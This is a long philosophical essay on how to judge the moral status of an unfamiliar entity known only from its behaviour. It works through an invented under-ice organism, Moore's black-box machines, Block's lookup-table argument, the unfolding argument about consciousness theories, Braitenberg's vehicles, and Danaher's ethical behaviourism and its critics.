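# The moral status of newly encountered entities known only by their behaviour

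## What does it mean to ask whether an unknown entity matters morally?

An entity has moral status if it matters morally in its own right. Nearly everyone agrees that adult humans have it and fingernails don't. People have long disagreed about animals, embryos, permanently unconscious people and ecosystems, and more recently about artificial beings. In most of these disputes, both sides can find out a good deal about how the being works inside. That knowledge is missing for an entity known only by its behaviour. Observers can see it move, feed and respond, but they don't know what produces this behaviour. Asking whether it matters morally means asking what consideration it should get and what anyone would have to find out in order to say.

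### The terms

Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, define moral status as mattering, at least to some degree, from the moral point of view for one's own sake. The phrase "for one's own sake" is important. A man who kicks his neighbour's bicycle wrongs the neighbour, not the bicycle. If he kicks the neighbour's dog, most people see a further reason against it, which would remain even if the dog were a stray and nobody ever found out. Kant thought people should avoid cruelty to animals because the habit might spread to their treatment of other humans. That reason concerns the sake of humans, so it does not give the dog moral status. Similarly, scientists may want to protect an unfamiliar entity because it is rare or because they could learn from it, but neither reason shows that it matters for its own sake.

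Under David DeGrazia's definition, discussed in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), a being has moral status if moral agents have obligations regarding it, it has interests, and the obligations rest at least partly on those interests. The second condition is hard to apply to an unknown entity, since nobody can weigh its interests before deciding whether it has any. Many philosophers add that moral status comes in degrees, with adult humans at or near the top. Jaworska and Tannenbaum point out that a person would need a reason to cut up and throw away even a being of very low status, but needs none to do the same to a fingernail.

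Phenomenal consciousness means having subjective experience of any kind, so that there is something it is like to be the entity. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) gives the example of a child chasing a ball across a field. Both are moving, but only the child has experiences, such as smelling the grass, seeing the sky and enjoying the chase. Even in a being that is certainly conscious, skilled behaviour can come from unfelt processing. When a person picks up a cup, for example, the brain makes tiny corrections to the grip that the person never feels.

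Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Seeing a faint patch of grey at the edge of vision may be an experience without feeling good or bad. Some scientists use the word far more loosely. In 2022, a group that had connected about a million neurons grown in a dish to the paddle in a game of Pong called the network sentient because it responded adaptively to sensory input. Birch objects that all living cells would probably pass that test, including the cells of a brain-dead human. Almost anything that reacts to a probe would also pass, so the loose sense doesn't help us assess an unknown entity.

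The remaining two terms concern knowledge of the entity. Its causal organisation is its parts, the states they take, and the way these produce one another and the behaviour. In an old wall thermostat, for example, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a contact, and the current starts the boiler. Observational access is the ability to watch what a thing does and how it responds, without knowing what produces the response. Someone who has only noticed that the boiler starts on cold evenings has observational access to the thermostat. They can't tell from this whether it contains a metal strip, because a digital thermostat without one would start the boiler on the same evenings.

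### An invented organism

The ice-sea organism is an invented example that can be held fixed throughout the discussion. Nobody has found anything like it. It lives in a sealed sea under ice and withdraws from warm probes. It avoids places where it was warmed before, and crosses a warm zone only for rich food. It exchanges pulses with others. It has no visible nerves, its chemistry is unknown, and cutting it open kills it.

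Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, allow a default presumption that behaviourally sophisticated aliens are conscious, but they withdraw it for things designed to mimic the outward signs of consciousness. Nothing suggests that anyone built this organism, so we have no reason to suspect that a designer gave it those signs for an audience.

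The organism is a harder case than the aliens of film. In Nautilus' *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* (2017), Peter Singer describes asking his students whether it would have been acceptable for scientists to kill and dissect E.T., the stranded visitor in Steven Spielberg's film, for the sake of extremely interesting research. They unanimously say no, which shows, as Singer argues, that moral concern is not limited to humans. But E.T. is homesick and befriends a ten-year-old, and the students have no doubt about what he feels. If all we knew about an animal was that it backs away from warmth, the principle about species would still hold, but we could not tell from it whether the animal is one of the beings it covers.

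### What might give it moral status, and could anyone see it?

Persson (2012), in *The Moral Status of Extraterrestrial Life*, applied the most important theories of moral status to life from beyond Earth. The answers ranged from very strong protection for all such life and its environments to total exclusion. They differ because the theories disagree about the ground of moral status, meaning the property that confers it. The grounds also differ greatly in how much of them an outside observer could detect.

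Birch identifies three very different ethical theories that give sentience a special place. The classical utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, held that pleasure and the absence of pain are the only things worth promoting for their own sake. Christine Korsgaard, working in Kant's tradition, holds that an animal's ends deserve respect because the animal values them, and that it values them through experiences that feel good or bad. Martha Nussbaum restricts justice to beings that feel drawn to what they see as good and averse to what they see as bad. Behaviour can give evidence of such feelings but cannot show them directly. We would expect the ice-sea organism to retreat from the probe if warmth felt bad to it, but also if it contained something like the thermostat's metal strip. Its later avoidance of the place is more telling, because the encounter must have left a lasting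 change inside it, though that change may not have involved any feeling.

Some philosophers think experience matters morally even when it is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. They sometimes imagine a "philosophical Vulcan", an exaggerated version of the unemotional species in *Star Trek*, which perceives, thinks, remembers and pursues projects, though nothing ever feels good or bad to it. Destroying such a being for no reason seems wrong. Andrew Lee's example of an animal whose whole conscious life is an experience of slight brightness suggests the opposite. It is hard to see why that experience should give the animal a higher moral status than a similarly behaving animal without it. Birch reconciles the two examples by asking whether events that promote or thwart a being's interests register in its experience. They do for the Vulcan, through its conscious endorsement of its goals, but not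 for Lee's animal.

If any experience at all is enough for an entity to matter morally, its behaviour is almost useless as evidence of whether it does. Pain tends to make an animal avoid things, so researchers can look for avoidance, but an experience such as a constant faint brightness need not affect what the animal does.

Agency is easier to observe. In the basic sense, an agent acts on internal representations of its goals, such as the food it expects to find at a certain spot. Nicolas Delon and colleagues proposed in 2020 that agency might be enough for moral status, even without sentience. An observer cannot see the internal representation, but can block the usual path to the food and watch whether the animal finds another. Choices can also show preferences. The ice-sea organism enters the warm zone only for rich food, which is a preference in a thin sense. Jaworska and Tannenbaum distinguish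 having preferences from valuing, which involves thinking of something as good or worthy, and the crossing gives no sign that the organism does this.

The difficulty with agency is showing that it matters morally without sentience. Birch asks about a robotic vacuum cleaner crossing a carpet, and supposes for the sake of argument that it feels nothing. If its thwarted goals count morally, then either the interests of sentient beings always come first, which makes the view very close to one that bases moral status on sentience, or the frustrated goals of enough vacuum cleaners outweigh a grave interest of an animal. He treats the latter position as reasonable but hard to defend, which seems about right. So behaviour is fairly good evidence of agency, but agency alone has doubtful moral weight.

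Kant required much more than agency. He required the capacity to set one's own ends by practical reasoning. Behaviour could be strong evidence of this capacity, since a stranger that bargained, kept promises and objected to its treatment would leave little doubt of its intelligence. The absence of such behaviour is only weak evidence that an entity lacks moral status. Human infants do none of these things, and a common objection to Kant's standard is that it excludes them. The pulses are not yet useful evidence either, because they may carry messages or may only keep the animals spaced apart.

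Some environmental philosophers, including Paul Taylor and Arne Naess, base moral status on having a good of one's own that others can enhance or damage, which every living thing has. The ice-sea organism feeds, which is better evidence of life than movement, since machines move and trees hardly do. Anyone who accepts this view could therefore grant the organism some status without settling whether it experiences anything. But they would have to grant bacteria some status too. Birch describes a vet with an infected dog who wonders how many bacteria it would take for their interests to outweigh the dog's, and he thinks the vet has already gone wrong by asking. Being alive would give the organism some kind of claim, but it would not settle whether warming it is more like hurting a dog or heating a culture dish.

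The remaining possible basis for moral status is relationships. Eva Kittay holds that being someone's child is enough for full moral status. Elizabeth Anderson gives weight to a capacity for mutual accommodation, combined with membership in human society. Observers can study relationships in part by recording who signals to whom and who adjusts to whom. The organisms' exchange of pulses suggests that they interact with one another. Their contact with humans is recent, and so far humans have only warmed them.

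Jaworska and Tannenbaum raise a deeper objection. A special relationship gives reasons only to those who stand in it, whereas moral status should give reasons to everyone. If a human infant is protected because it shares our species, a visiting Martian would have no reason to spare it. Humans who encounter an entity under the ice would be in the Martian's position, because they would not share its species.

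Research with better instruments might one day show whether the organism feels anything, but it could not show whether feeling is what matters morally. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* includes the term "moral confusion", from a debate over mixing human and animal cells, for being unsure of a being's moral status and unable to work out how to become less unsure. Many people already have some moral confusion about embryos, for example, or about patients in a vegetative state.

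### The unresponsive patient in reverse

The patients' case is the reverse of the ice-sea organism's. Observers' knowledge of a being can vary both in how much behaviour they see and in how well they understand its causal organisation.

| | Organisation comparatively well understood | Organisation not understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour observed** | A healthy dog | The ice-sea organism |
| **Little or no behaviour observed** | An unresponsive patient | A still, sealed object of unknown origin |

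Even the human brain is only partly understood, since no agreed theory explains how any brain gives rise to experience. But doctors do know that a patient has a human brain and that human brains ordinarily support experience.

Kate Bainbridge was 26 when she contracted an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord. For about five months she slept and woke but did not respond to anyone. She had a breathing tube in her throat and a feeding tube, and nobody explained either to her, because her doctors wrongly presumed she was unconscious. After she recovered enough to use a keyboard, she reported that the suctioning of her airway had been frightening and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain. The people around her had taken her silence to mean she was unconscious, though the kind of brain she had gave them good reason to doubt this all along, and she could eventually correct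 them in a language they shared.

Observers can see plenty of the ice-sea organism's behaviour, but it has no familiar brain, and interpreting behaviour usually depends on knowledge from other sources. Singer sets out the ordinary reasoning in Nautilus. People recognise suffering in other beings by analogy with their own. They know that an injury excites their nerves, that it hurts, and that they pull away. If an animal has a sufficiently similar nervous system and pulls away in a similar fashion, it probably feels pain too, since it and humans have common ancestors and the machinery they share plausibly works in a similar way. For the ice-sea organism, most of this evidence is missing. Observers see it withdraw from a probe, but they have found no nerves in it to compare with their own, and no evidence of common ancestry to suggest that its withdrawal involves anything like what happens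 in a human.

Confidence weakens well before that point. Birch has met very few people who can keep doubting that cats, dogs and rats are sentient. Some begin to doubt at birds, which split from the mammal line between 170 and 340 million years ago, others at fishes, and most at octopuses, crabs and spiders, which split from the human line at least 560 million years ago. Singer repeats Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark that an octopus is probably the nearest thing to an intelligent alien that anyone will meet. Even an octopus is not very close to an alien, because it has neurons and shares a remote, worm-like ancestor with humans. Birch and his colleagues could draw on more than three hundred studies when they advised the British government on octopuses, crabs and their relatives. He now classes octopuses as sentience candidates, meaning that the evidence makes their sentience a realistic possibility.

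Anatomy also helps researchers avoid misreading behaviour. The limited evidence on sharks suggests that they have damage receptors in the head but nowhere else. Someone who saw a shark ignore a wound in its flank might conclude that sharks feel no pain, but knowing about the receptors would lead them to the narrower conclusion that a wound there probably does not feel to a shark as it would to a human. Birch speculates that a serious wound there might feel like everything going badly wrong at once, in no particular place. Observers of the ice-sea organism have no anatomical evidence to guide them like this. Warmth may cause it pain, an unpleasant state for which humans have no word, or no feeling at all. If it ignored a cut, that would be just as hard to interpret. Cutting one open might reveal its anatomy but would also kill it, which would need justifying if the organism has any moral status.

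## How much can behaviour tell us about what is going on inside?

Observers who won't cut the ice-sea organism open can still touch it, warm it, offer it food or leave it alone, and record what it does each time. Engineers call a system a black box when they study it only through its inputs and outputs. How much such a record can reveal about the causal organisation inside is partly a mathematical question, and it has an exact answer for one simple class of systems.

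### Sealed machines

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, imagined an experimenter who can send signals into a sealed machine and read its outputs, but cannot open it. The machine is always in one of a limited number of states. At each step it receives an input, produces an output and moves to its next state, according to fixed rules. A state here means whatever in the machine's present condition affects what it will do from now on, so the same input can produce different outputs at different times.

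Take a creature with two states, ready and quiet. Each second, something either touches it or leaves it alone.

| State | If touched | If left alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Ready** | Flinches, becomes quiet | Keeps still, stays ready |
| **Quiet** | Keeps still, stays quiet | Keeps still, becomes ready |

The first touch makes it flinch. Further touches, one a second, get no response, and after a single untouched second it will flinch again. (In Moore's own machines the output depends on the state alone. Letting it depend on the input as well makes the table shorter and doesn't affect the results described here.)

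Suppose somebody builds a machine with three states: ready, quiet-odd and quiet-even. The first touch makes it flinch and puts it in quiet-odd. Each further touch switches it between the two quiet states without any movement, and an untouched second returns it to ready. Unlike the creature, this machine keeps track of whether it has had an odd or an even number of touches in a row. But its responses never depend on this, so nobody could tell the two apart by any series of touches and pauses, however long. Moore proved that among machines that can always get from any state to any other, each family with the same behaviour has exactly one smallest member. A perfect experimenter could work out what that smallest machine is, but not whether it is the machine being tested.

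The table also does not show what the states are made of. The quiet state might be a muscle short of fuel or a trace left by the last touch. Testing a greater variety of inputs would help distinguish between these. If the quiet creature flinched as soon as something warmed it, its muscle was not exhausted. Behaviour is good for ruling out possible designs in this way, and one unexpected response can eliminate a whole group of them.

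Ruling out every wrong answer is much harder. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on any machine, another machine would give the same results but later behave differently. For example, another creature could flinch again at the thousandth touch in an unbroken run. Someone who stopped at 999 would have the same notes for it as for the first creature. If they went on to a thousand, they still couldn't rule out a creature that flinches again only at the two-thousandth.

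Some finite experiment will identify a machine if we know in advance that it has at most a certain number of states and it can always return to any of them. The experiment can't distinguish the machine from others with the same behaviour. Counting to a thousand takes about a thousand states, so someone who knew that there were no more than ten could rule out the creature that counts. Moore showed that in a machine with n states, n − 1 inputs are enough to separate any two states that differ in behaviour, so a single touch is enough to separate the two states of the two-state creature.

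This limit on the number of states can't come from the experiment itself. A finite body does have such a limit, but for a living thing it would be far too high to help anyone testing it. Even three hundred parts that are each either on or off can be arranged in about 2 × 10^90 ways. Animals also break Moore's other condition, because they age, get injured and die, and can't return to earlier states.

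Testing can destroy information too. Moore described a four-state machine in which any two states behave differently under some test, but no single run can always reveal which state the machine started in. Each of its two inputs merges a different pair of states, sending both to the same next state, so the first input the experimenter tries may erase a difference that only the other could have shown. Several copies in the same starting state would solve the problem. Observers of the ice-sea organism could compare many individuals, but they couldn't be sure these had started in the same state. They also couldn't reset an individual they had already warmed.

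### A machine that looks up its answers

The creature and the three-state machine differ only slightly inside. Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that differs internally as much as possible from the person it resembles. Block was arguing against the idea that intelligence, in the sense of thought or reason, is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Alan Turing's test is based on a similar idea. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

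Block imagines programmers who list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which at least one party talks sense. When a judge types a sentence, a machine using this list picks at random a conversation that begins with that sentence and types out the second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types out the fourth. It can pass any test of up to an hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the clever remarks are the programmers' own. He compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by playing each one's moves against the other.

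The example doesn't depend on language. Block imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras, with each frame a grid of black and white dots. The number of possible frames is finite, so the number of sequences of a given length is too. In principle, programmers could store a movement for every sequence to make a robot that swims, feeds and backs away from things by looking up each movement. In Moore's terms, such a table is a machine with a separate state for every possible past.

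Block accepts that something with strange insides can have a mind. He also imagines Martians who trade with humans and write for human journals, until psychologists on both sides discover that Martian and human mental machinery are very different. To conclude that the Martians were never intelligent would be, in his words, "crude human chauvinism". He claims only that at least one kind of mechanism is not enough for intelligence, whatever behaviour it produces. So the ice-sea organism's organisation would not count against it just for being unfamiliar, but it might if it were of the wrong kind. The lookup table example concerns intelligence, and applying it to feeling requires a further argument, which Block attempted later with an android called Commander Data.

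A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine is not intelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If that is right, observers might not need to look inside to tell. But it is hard to see what they would notice, since the programmers chose only replies that a sensible person could have given.

### The size of the table

A complete table needs an entry for every possible history. If an experimenter delivers one of ten different stimuli each second, there are 10 possible histories after one second, 100 after two, and 10^100 after a hundred. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10^20 entries for the table to cover those hundred seconds of behaviour.

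Block knew that his own machine had this problem, and estimated that an hour's conversation would need about 10^1500 strings of sentences. He answered that the machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition that gives the wrong result for an imaginary machine is a bad one, even if nobody could build the machine.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts this but asks what a judge can conclude about a machine in the actual universe. Atoms don't set a strict limit on storage, so he used estimates of all the information the universe could hold, including a very generous one of 10^200 bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of possible conversations roughly doubles with each character and passes 10^200 after about 670 characters, or 140 words. The universe therefore couldn't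 store a table that covered even less than a minute of unrestricted talk. His tighter estimates are 10^120 bits and, leaving out storage in gravity itself, 10^90. The table for a hundred seconds of stimuli would exceed 10^90 bits but not 10^120, while a table for 121 seconds would exceed both.

This reasoning has a gap, which Shieber fills with statistics. A table could be small if it contained only the answers to the questions the judge was going to ask, so the judge has to choose questions at random from everything that could be asked. Shieber compares this with throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If most of a large number of darts land on red, most of the board is probably red. In the same way, if a subject can handle less than half of all possible tests, the chance that it would pass three quarters of 100 randomly chosen tests is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 tests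 it is about 1 in 10^27. Observers of the organism could also choose their tests at random, but only from the kinds of stimulus they had thought of, so they might never try the one that matters most to it.

Block anticipated the appeal to size. He argued that anyone who requires the machine not to be impossibly large is already setting a requirement about its insides, and so concedes that the insides matter. He seems right about that, but Shieber's point is more useful to observers, because they can use it to infer something about the inside of an unopened black box. If the box responds suitably to a wide enough range of unforeseen histories, it is not a pure lookup table and must produce its responses from something much smaller than a list of them.

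Many things are smaller than the list, including the two-state creature and the three-state machine. Block describes a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and moves a robot accordingly. It would not grow explosively as the test went on, and Block thinks it would not be intelligent either, though he admits that this needs more argument. He also suggests combining a modest table with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about two hundred lines that picked out words such as "father" and returned stock questions about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, not to have shown that passing the test proves intelligence.

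### Loops that behaviour doesn't show

Some theories of consciousness depend on a difference in internal design that is very hard to detect from outside. In a feedforward network, signals travel in one direction, from input to output. In a recurrent network, some signals travel back and affect the parts they came from. According to recurrent processing theory, the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious, and experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. Integrated information theory assigns each system a quantity, Φ, that depends on how its parts affect one another. A purely feedforward system always has a Φ of zero, so according to the theory it is never conscious.

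Doerig, Schurger and colleagues point out in *The Unfolding Argument* (2019) that a feedforward network can copy the input and output of any recurrent network as closely as anyone likes. For example, a device might stay on alert after a single hot touch. In the recurrent version, a switch feeds its output back into itself, so it stays on once heat has turned it on. To build a feedforward version that works for a hundred seconds, an engineer connects a hundred copies of the switch in a row. Each copy receives the reading for one second and the result from the copy before it, so signals only travel forward. The two devices respond identically for a hundred seconds, but the feedforward version needs more switches to work for longer.

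This takes a hundred switches, not 10^100 table entries, so Shieber's bound doesn't rule it out. Supporters of integrated information theory don't dispute the mathematics. *Consciousness* (2014), which sets out the theory, grants that a feedforward twin exists for computations of limited length, though the twin generally needs many more components. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) gives another way to build the twin, using a theorem to break a machine into a chain of simpler ones in which influence passes only one way.

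Doerig and his colleagues conclude from this that theories like recurrent processing theory are either false or outside science. Researchers test theories of consciousness against what people report. In one kind of experiment, they flash a picture and then hide it with a second one, so that people only sometimes see the first. Recurrent activity in the visual cortex accompanies seeing it, which seems to support recurrent processing theory. But a feedforward network could give exactly the same reports, and the theory implies that it would see nothing. Researchers can't use the brain activity itself to decide which network is conscious, because they ran the experiment to find out which activity matters. Doerig and his colleagues argue that stimulating the brain directly doesn't help either, because it is one more input.

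In *Falsification and Consciousness* (2021), Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel extended the problem to many theories that say nothing about loops. To test almost any theory, an experimenter compares the experience it predicts from facts about the inside of a system with the experience inferred from the system's reports or other behaviour. If the prediction and the inference can vary independently, then in principle somebody can change the inside so that the prediction changes while the behaviour and the inference stay the same, and the theory fails. If instead the behaviour completely determines the prediction, the prediction and the inference can never disagree, so no experiment could count against the theory.

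In 2021, Marius Usher argued against the unfolding argument on the grounds that a recurrent network and its unfolded version match only in fixed relations between input and output, not in their timing or how they react to damage. Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues objected that the argument assumes the behaviourism that its targets reject. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) compares a recurrent machine with its unfolded version and with a table that stores an output for every input history. Tests of input and output cannot distinguish the three, but changing an internal part and observing the consequences might well do so.

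Under integrated information theory, systems that behave in the same way can differ in experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small systems that count coins and give an output after the eighth. They also pass through equivalent sequences of overall states, but their parts affect one another differently, so the theory does not treat them as equivalent in experience. This position is consistent, but it doesn't explain how anyone could check that the theory is right about these systems.

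Supporters of recurrent processing theory can also choose whether to treat recurrence as a feature of the algorithm or of the physical wiring, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains. If they choose the algorithm, the feedforward twin may count as equivalent to the recurrent system, and the argument would then no longer count against the theory. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) treats this choice as a matter of interpretation and the wider debate as unsettled.

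These replies defend research on human brains fairly well, since scientists can scan and stimulate those brains and people can describe their experience. They help much less with the ice-sea organism, because most of them rely on looking inside, interfering with the parts or starting from a being already known to be conscious. Even if these theories are scientific, watching the organism won't tell observers whether its signals travel in loops. If experience requires loops, the organism's behaviour leaves open whether it meets that requirement.

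Behaviour can still make some designs more likely than others. *Consciousness* calls the input-output behaviour of evolved organisms "a good first guess" about whether they are conscious. One reason to agree is that a design with loops can usually do the same job as a design without them using fewer parts, and a body has to grow and feed every part. This reasoning seems sound for animals on Earth. Applying it to the organism assumes that the organism evolved under similar pressures. That is plausible, since nothing suggests that anyone built it, but its behaviour alone doesn't establish this.

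### Why it is easier to build than to guess

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg imagines building a vehicle with two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, each driving a wheel. A wire connects each sensor to the motor on the same side, and more light makes the motor run faster. If a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor receives more light, the left wheel turns faster, and the vehicle swerves right, away from the lamp. It slows down as it reaches darker places. If the builder crosses the wires, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and speeds up until it hits the lamp. Braitenberg says that someone who didn't know about the wires would think the first vehicle was afraid of the lamp and the second was aggressive towards it.

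With heat sensors in place of light sensors, the first vehicle would withdraw from a warm probe much as the ice-sea organism does. Avoiding the place afterwards takes memory, and Braitenberg gives his later vehicles a wire that conducts better after the parts at its two ends have been active together. If a wire like this linked the heat sensor to whatever registers the vehicle's surroundings, the surroundings alone could then make it turn away. The vehicle would also cross a warm zone only for rich food if a strong signal from a food sensor could cancel the turn, and a hobbyist could probably build all of this.

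It is much harder to work out a mechanism from its behaviour than to build one and see what it does. Braitenberg calls this the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. A builder starts with the parts and works out what they will do, while an observer has to search for a mechanism that would produce the behaviour, and cannot tell from the behaviour alone which of many candidates is the real one. Braitenberg adds that people who analyse a mechanism from outside tend to overestimate how complicated it is.

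That tendency is a good reason to be careful about the organism, but it isn't evidence that the organism is as simple as a vehicle. The vehicle shows one way of producing the behaviour. A dog also backs away from a fire, remembers the place and tolerates some heat to reach meat. The same few parts could produce these behaviours, but hardly anyone would therefore doubt that the dog feels the heat.

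## Is behaviour alone enough for moral status?

Most people who see a dog jump back from a fire are sure that the heat hurt it, though few have seen a dog's nervous system. If they are entitled to be sure, it is hard to see why we should need more evidence from an unfamiliar entity that behaved the same way. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, John Danaher turned this idea into a rule, which he calls ethical behaviourism. He wrote it for robots, but it doesn't depend on an entity having a designer, and one of his examples is an alien.

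### Danaher's rule

Danaher's rule is that if a robot is roughly performatively equivalent to another entity that is widely agreed to have significant moral status, then it is right to give the robot the same status. Performative equivalence means consistently behaving like the other entity. Danaher requires only rough equivalence because no two humans behave exactly alike, and it would be odd to reject a robot's claim over a difference as trivial as never scratching its nose. What people owe the robot depends on which entity it behaves like. They would owe a robot that behaved like a mouse whatever they owe to mice, such as not hurting it without good reason.

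This is a problem for anyone who wants to treat similar cases differently. Suppose people think yelping and recoiling justify their duties to a dog. If something else yelps and recoils in much the same way, they must either accept the same duties towards it or stop relying on yelping and recoiling to justify their duties to the dog. Danaher thinks the second option only postpones the problem, because they would then have to rely on some other behaviour, which another entity could also match.

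He uses "behaviour" broadly, to mean any pattern that an outside observer can record, including brain activity. He includes brain activity because researchers can interpret it only with the help of ordinary behaviour. For example, a neuroscientist finds out which pattern goes with pleasure by asking people in a scanner what they are feeling.

Ethical behaviourism is a claim about evidence. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle held the much stronger view that talk of mental states is shorthand for talk of what people do and would do. The psychologists John Watson and B. F. Skinner held, as a rule of method, that psychology should stick to behaviour it can measure. Danaher applies a similar rule to ethics. He can agree that a dog matters because it feels pain, and that feeling pain is more than yelping. He holds only that the yelping and recoiling are enough to justify believing that the dog feels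 pain. He also treats a match in behaviour as sufficient for moral status but not necessary, so if the ice-sea organism's behaviour resembled nothing else's, that would not show that it lacks moral status.

Danaher's main argument is that we already judge all other minds by behaviour. Nobody can observe another being's consciousness or interests directly, so everyone has to infer them from something they can observe. His example is a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that looks and acts like a human but has no experiences. Danaher says we should treat it like any other human, because people must be able to follow a moral rule, and nobody could tell which being was the zombie. When a reviewer asked what we should do about a confirmed zombie, Danaher answered that no evidence could confirm it strongly enough to outweigh its behaviour.

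This argument works well against anyone who demands direct access to another mind before granting it moral status, but it doesn't show that acting like a dog is enough. If behaviour includes everything observable, even brain activity, then all our evidence about other minds is behavioural more or less by definition. A robot that matches a dog only in its movements matches a small part of that evidence. Danaher's argument is convincing only if behaviour is defined in the broad sense, which makes its conclusion less interesting.

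He is also suspicious of theories on which a being could be sentient without any outward sign, because such sentience could not guide action. That is a fair objection to using sentience as a practical guide, but suffering would be just as bad for a being that could not show it.

### Strange bodies and false performances

Danaher answers seven objections, several of which concern the ownership and design of robots. The objections that matter most for an unknown organism concern what it is made of and whether its behaviour might be misleading.

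He asks the reader to imagine learning that their spouse of twenty years, who is as loving as ever, comes from the Andromeda galaxy and has a silicon-based biology. Withdrawing moral status because of this discovery would take remarkable cruelty, so moral status can't depend on being made of the right material. This seems convincing, and it means that the organism's unknown chemistry doesn't count against it. But the couple have talked and lived together for twenty years, so the example supports trusting a very long and varied record over a surprising fact about chemistry. The organism's observers have seen only a few kinds of response.

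According to the objection about misleading behaviour, a machine could fake pain. Danaher compares this with a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg. If you see the friend jumping up and down the next day, and learn that nobody else heard about the leg, you have good reason to think it was an act. That reason comes from more of the friend's behaviour. If the friend had limped everywhere and complained to everyone, you would have had no reason to disbelieve them.

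This check is harder to run on the organism, even though nothing suggests that it is acting. You can catch the friend because you know what a sore leg stops people from doing. Nobody knows what the organism would stop doing if warmth hurt it, so observers can't yet tell which behaviour would be inconsistent with pain.

### What best explains the behaviour?

Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, asks how Danaher infers moral status from behaviour. One possibility is an argument from analogy: if a robot behaves like a dog, it probably matters morally as a dog does. But analogies usually give only moderate support, and we have nothing to compare some beings with. Smids imagines a robot animal that finds food like a hamster, roars like a lion when hit, and wags its tail like a dog when spoken to kindly. Overall, it isn't much like any animal. Yet if a robot dog with the same processing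 capacities mattered morally, this robot would too.

People credit hamsters, lions and dogs with feelings, though these animals behave very differently. Smids concludes that people are really relying on inference to the best explanation, accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for what they observe. When a man hits a dog, it screams, shrinks away and later avoids him. Pain would explain all of this, and people know from their own experience what pain makes them do.

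Read in this way, ethical behaviourism can at least begin to assess the organism, even though it matches no familiar animal as a whole. But this reading also changes the view. Feeling pain might cause an entity to scream, but having moral status doesn't, so observers have to decide which property confers moral status before they know what to infer from behaviour. And if they want the best explanation, they have no reason to ignore other facts that bear on it. Smids describes a robot dog that reacts to a blow exactly as a real dog does. It may scream because it feels pain, or because its designers made it simulate a dog in pain. The second explanation is much better, because we know about the designers and know that the robot has no nerves and no ancestry in common with us. Smids claims only that this robot's screams are poor evidence of pain, not that no robot could ever feel it.

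In *What Matters for Moral Status*, Danaher replies that critics have confused what confers moral status with what counts as evidence for it. He concedes that he can't be completely neutral about what confers it, but thinks he can be nearly neutral, because behaviour would be evidence for any of the mental properties philosophers have proposed. He also accepts inference to the best explanation as one way of applying his view, but maintains that other kinds of evidence are less reliable and so can't defeat the evidence of behaviour.

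Smids's argument seems stronger than Danaher's. If you hear someone crying for help behind a door and then find a tape recorder, you stop worrying, however realistic the cries were. Danaher could say that the recorder's workings are observable and so belong to its behaviour in the broad sense, but he would then be accepting that what is behind the door matters.

What is known about the organism's origin slightly strengthens the case that it feels pain. Nothing suggests that anyone designed it to look hurt, as someone did with the robot dog. But evolution might have given it an unfelt mechanism like the one in Braitenberg's vehicle, which would explain its behaviour about as well as pain would. For the dog by the fire, nerves and shared ancestry favour pain, which is why an unfamiliar entity might have to show more than the dog does. Observers of the organism have no such facts to go on, but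 they still have more reason to take pain seriously than the robot dog's owner, who knows that the robot has no nerves, while they have merely failed to see any in the organism.

### Does the view depend on a theory of mind?

Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, argues that we can't use ethical behaviourism to settle questions of moral status without settling what a mind is, though its apparent ability to do this is part of its appeal. He starts with a variant of Block's lookup-table machine, a double of a human being whose every movement comes from a chip that lists a response to each possible input. If a boulder were about to crush both the human and the double, and you could save only one, you should obviously save the human.

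Danaher can answer that the chip does nothing like what a brain does, so the two are not equivalent in his broad sense. But his view then matches functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. A functionalist would also say, for the same reason, that the double has no mind.

Köhler then considers a case that many people regard as a problem for functionalism. Everyone on Earth gets a phone and a list of instructions, and each person plays the part of one neuron by calling certain numbers when certain others call. (The example ignores the fact that there are far too few people for this.) The network controls a robot body, which behaves much as a human would. Someone who thinks this system has no mind would not hesitate to shut it down to save one human life. Functionalists may think it does have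 a mind. They point out that an intelligent being the size of a microbe, travelling through a human brain, would also see only scattered parts interacting in ways it couldn't make sense of. Anyone they persuade will find it much harder to choose between the network and the human.

People's judgements about moral status tend to follow their judgements about minds. Köhler makes the same point with teleo-functionalism, which holds that mental states depend partly on functions acquired through evolution. A manufactured android might lack that evolutionary history and therefore lack a mind, however it behaved. Anyone who believes this has no reason to accept ethical behaviourism.

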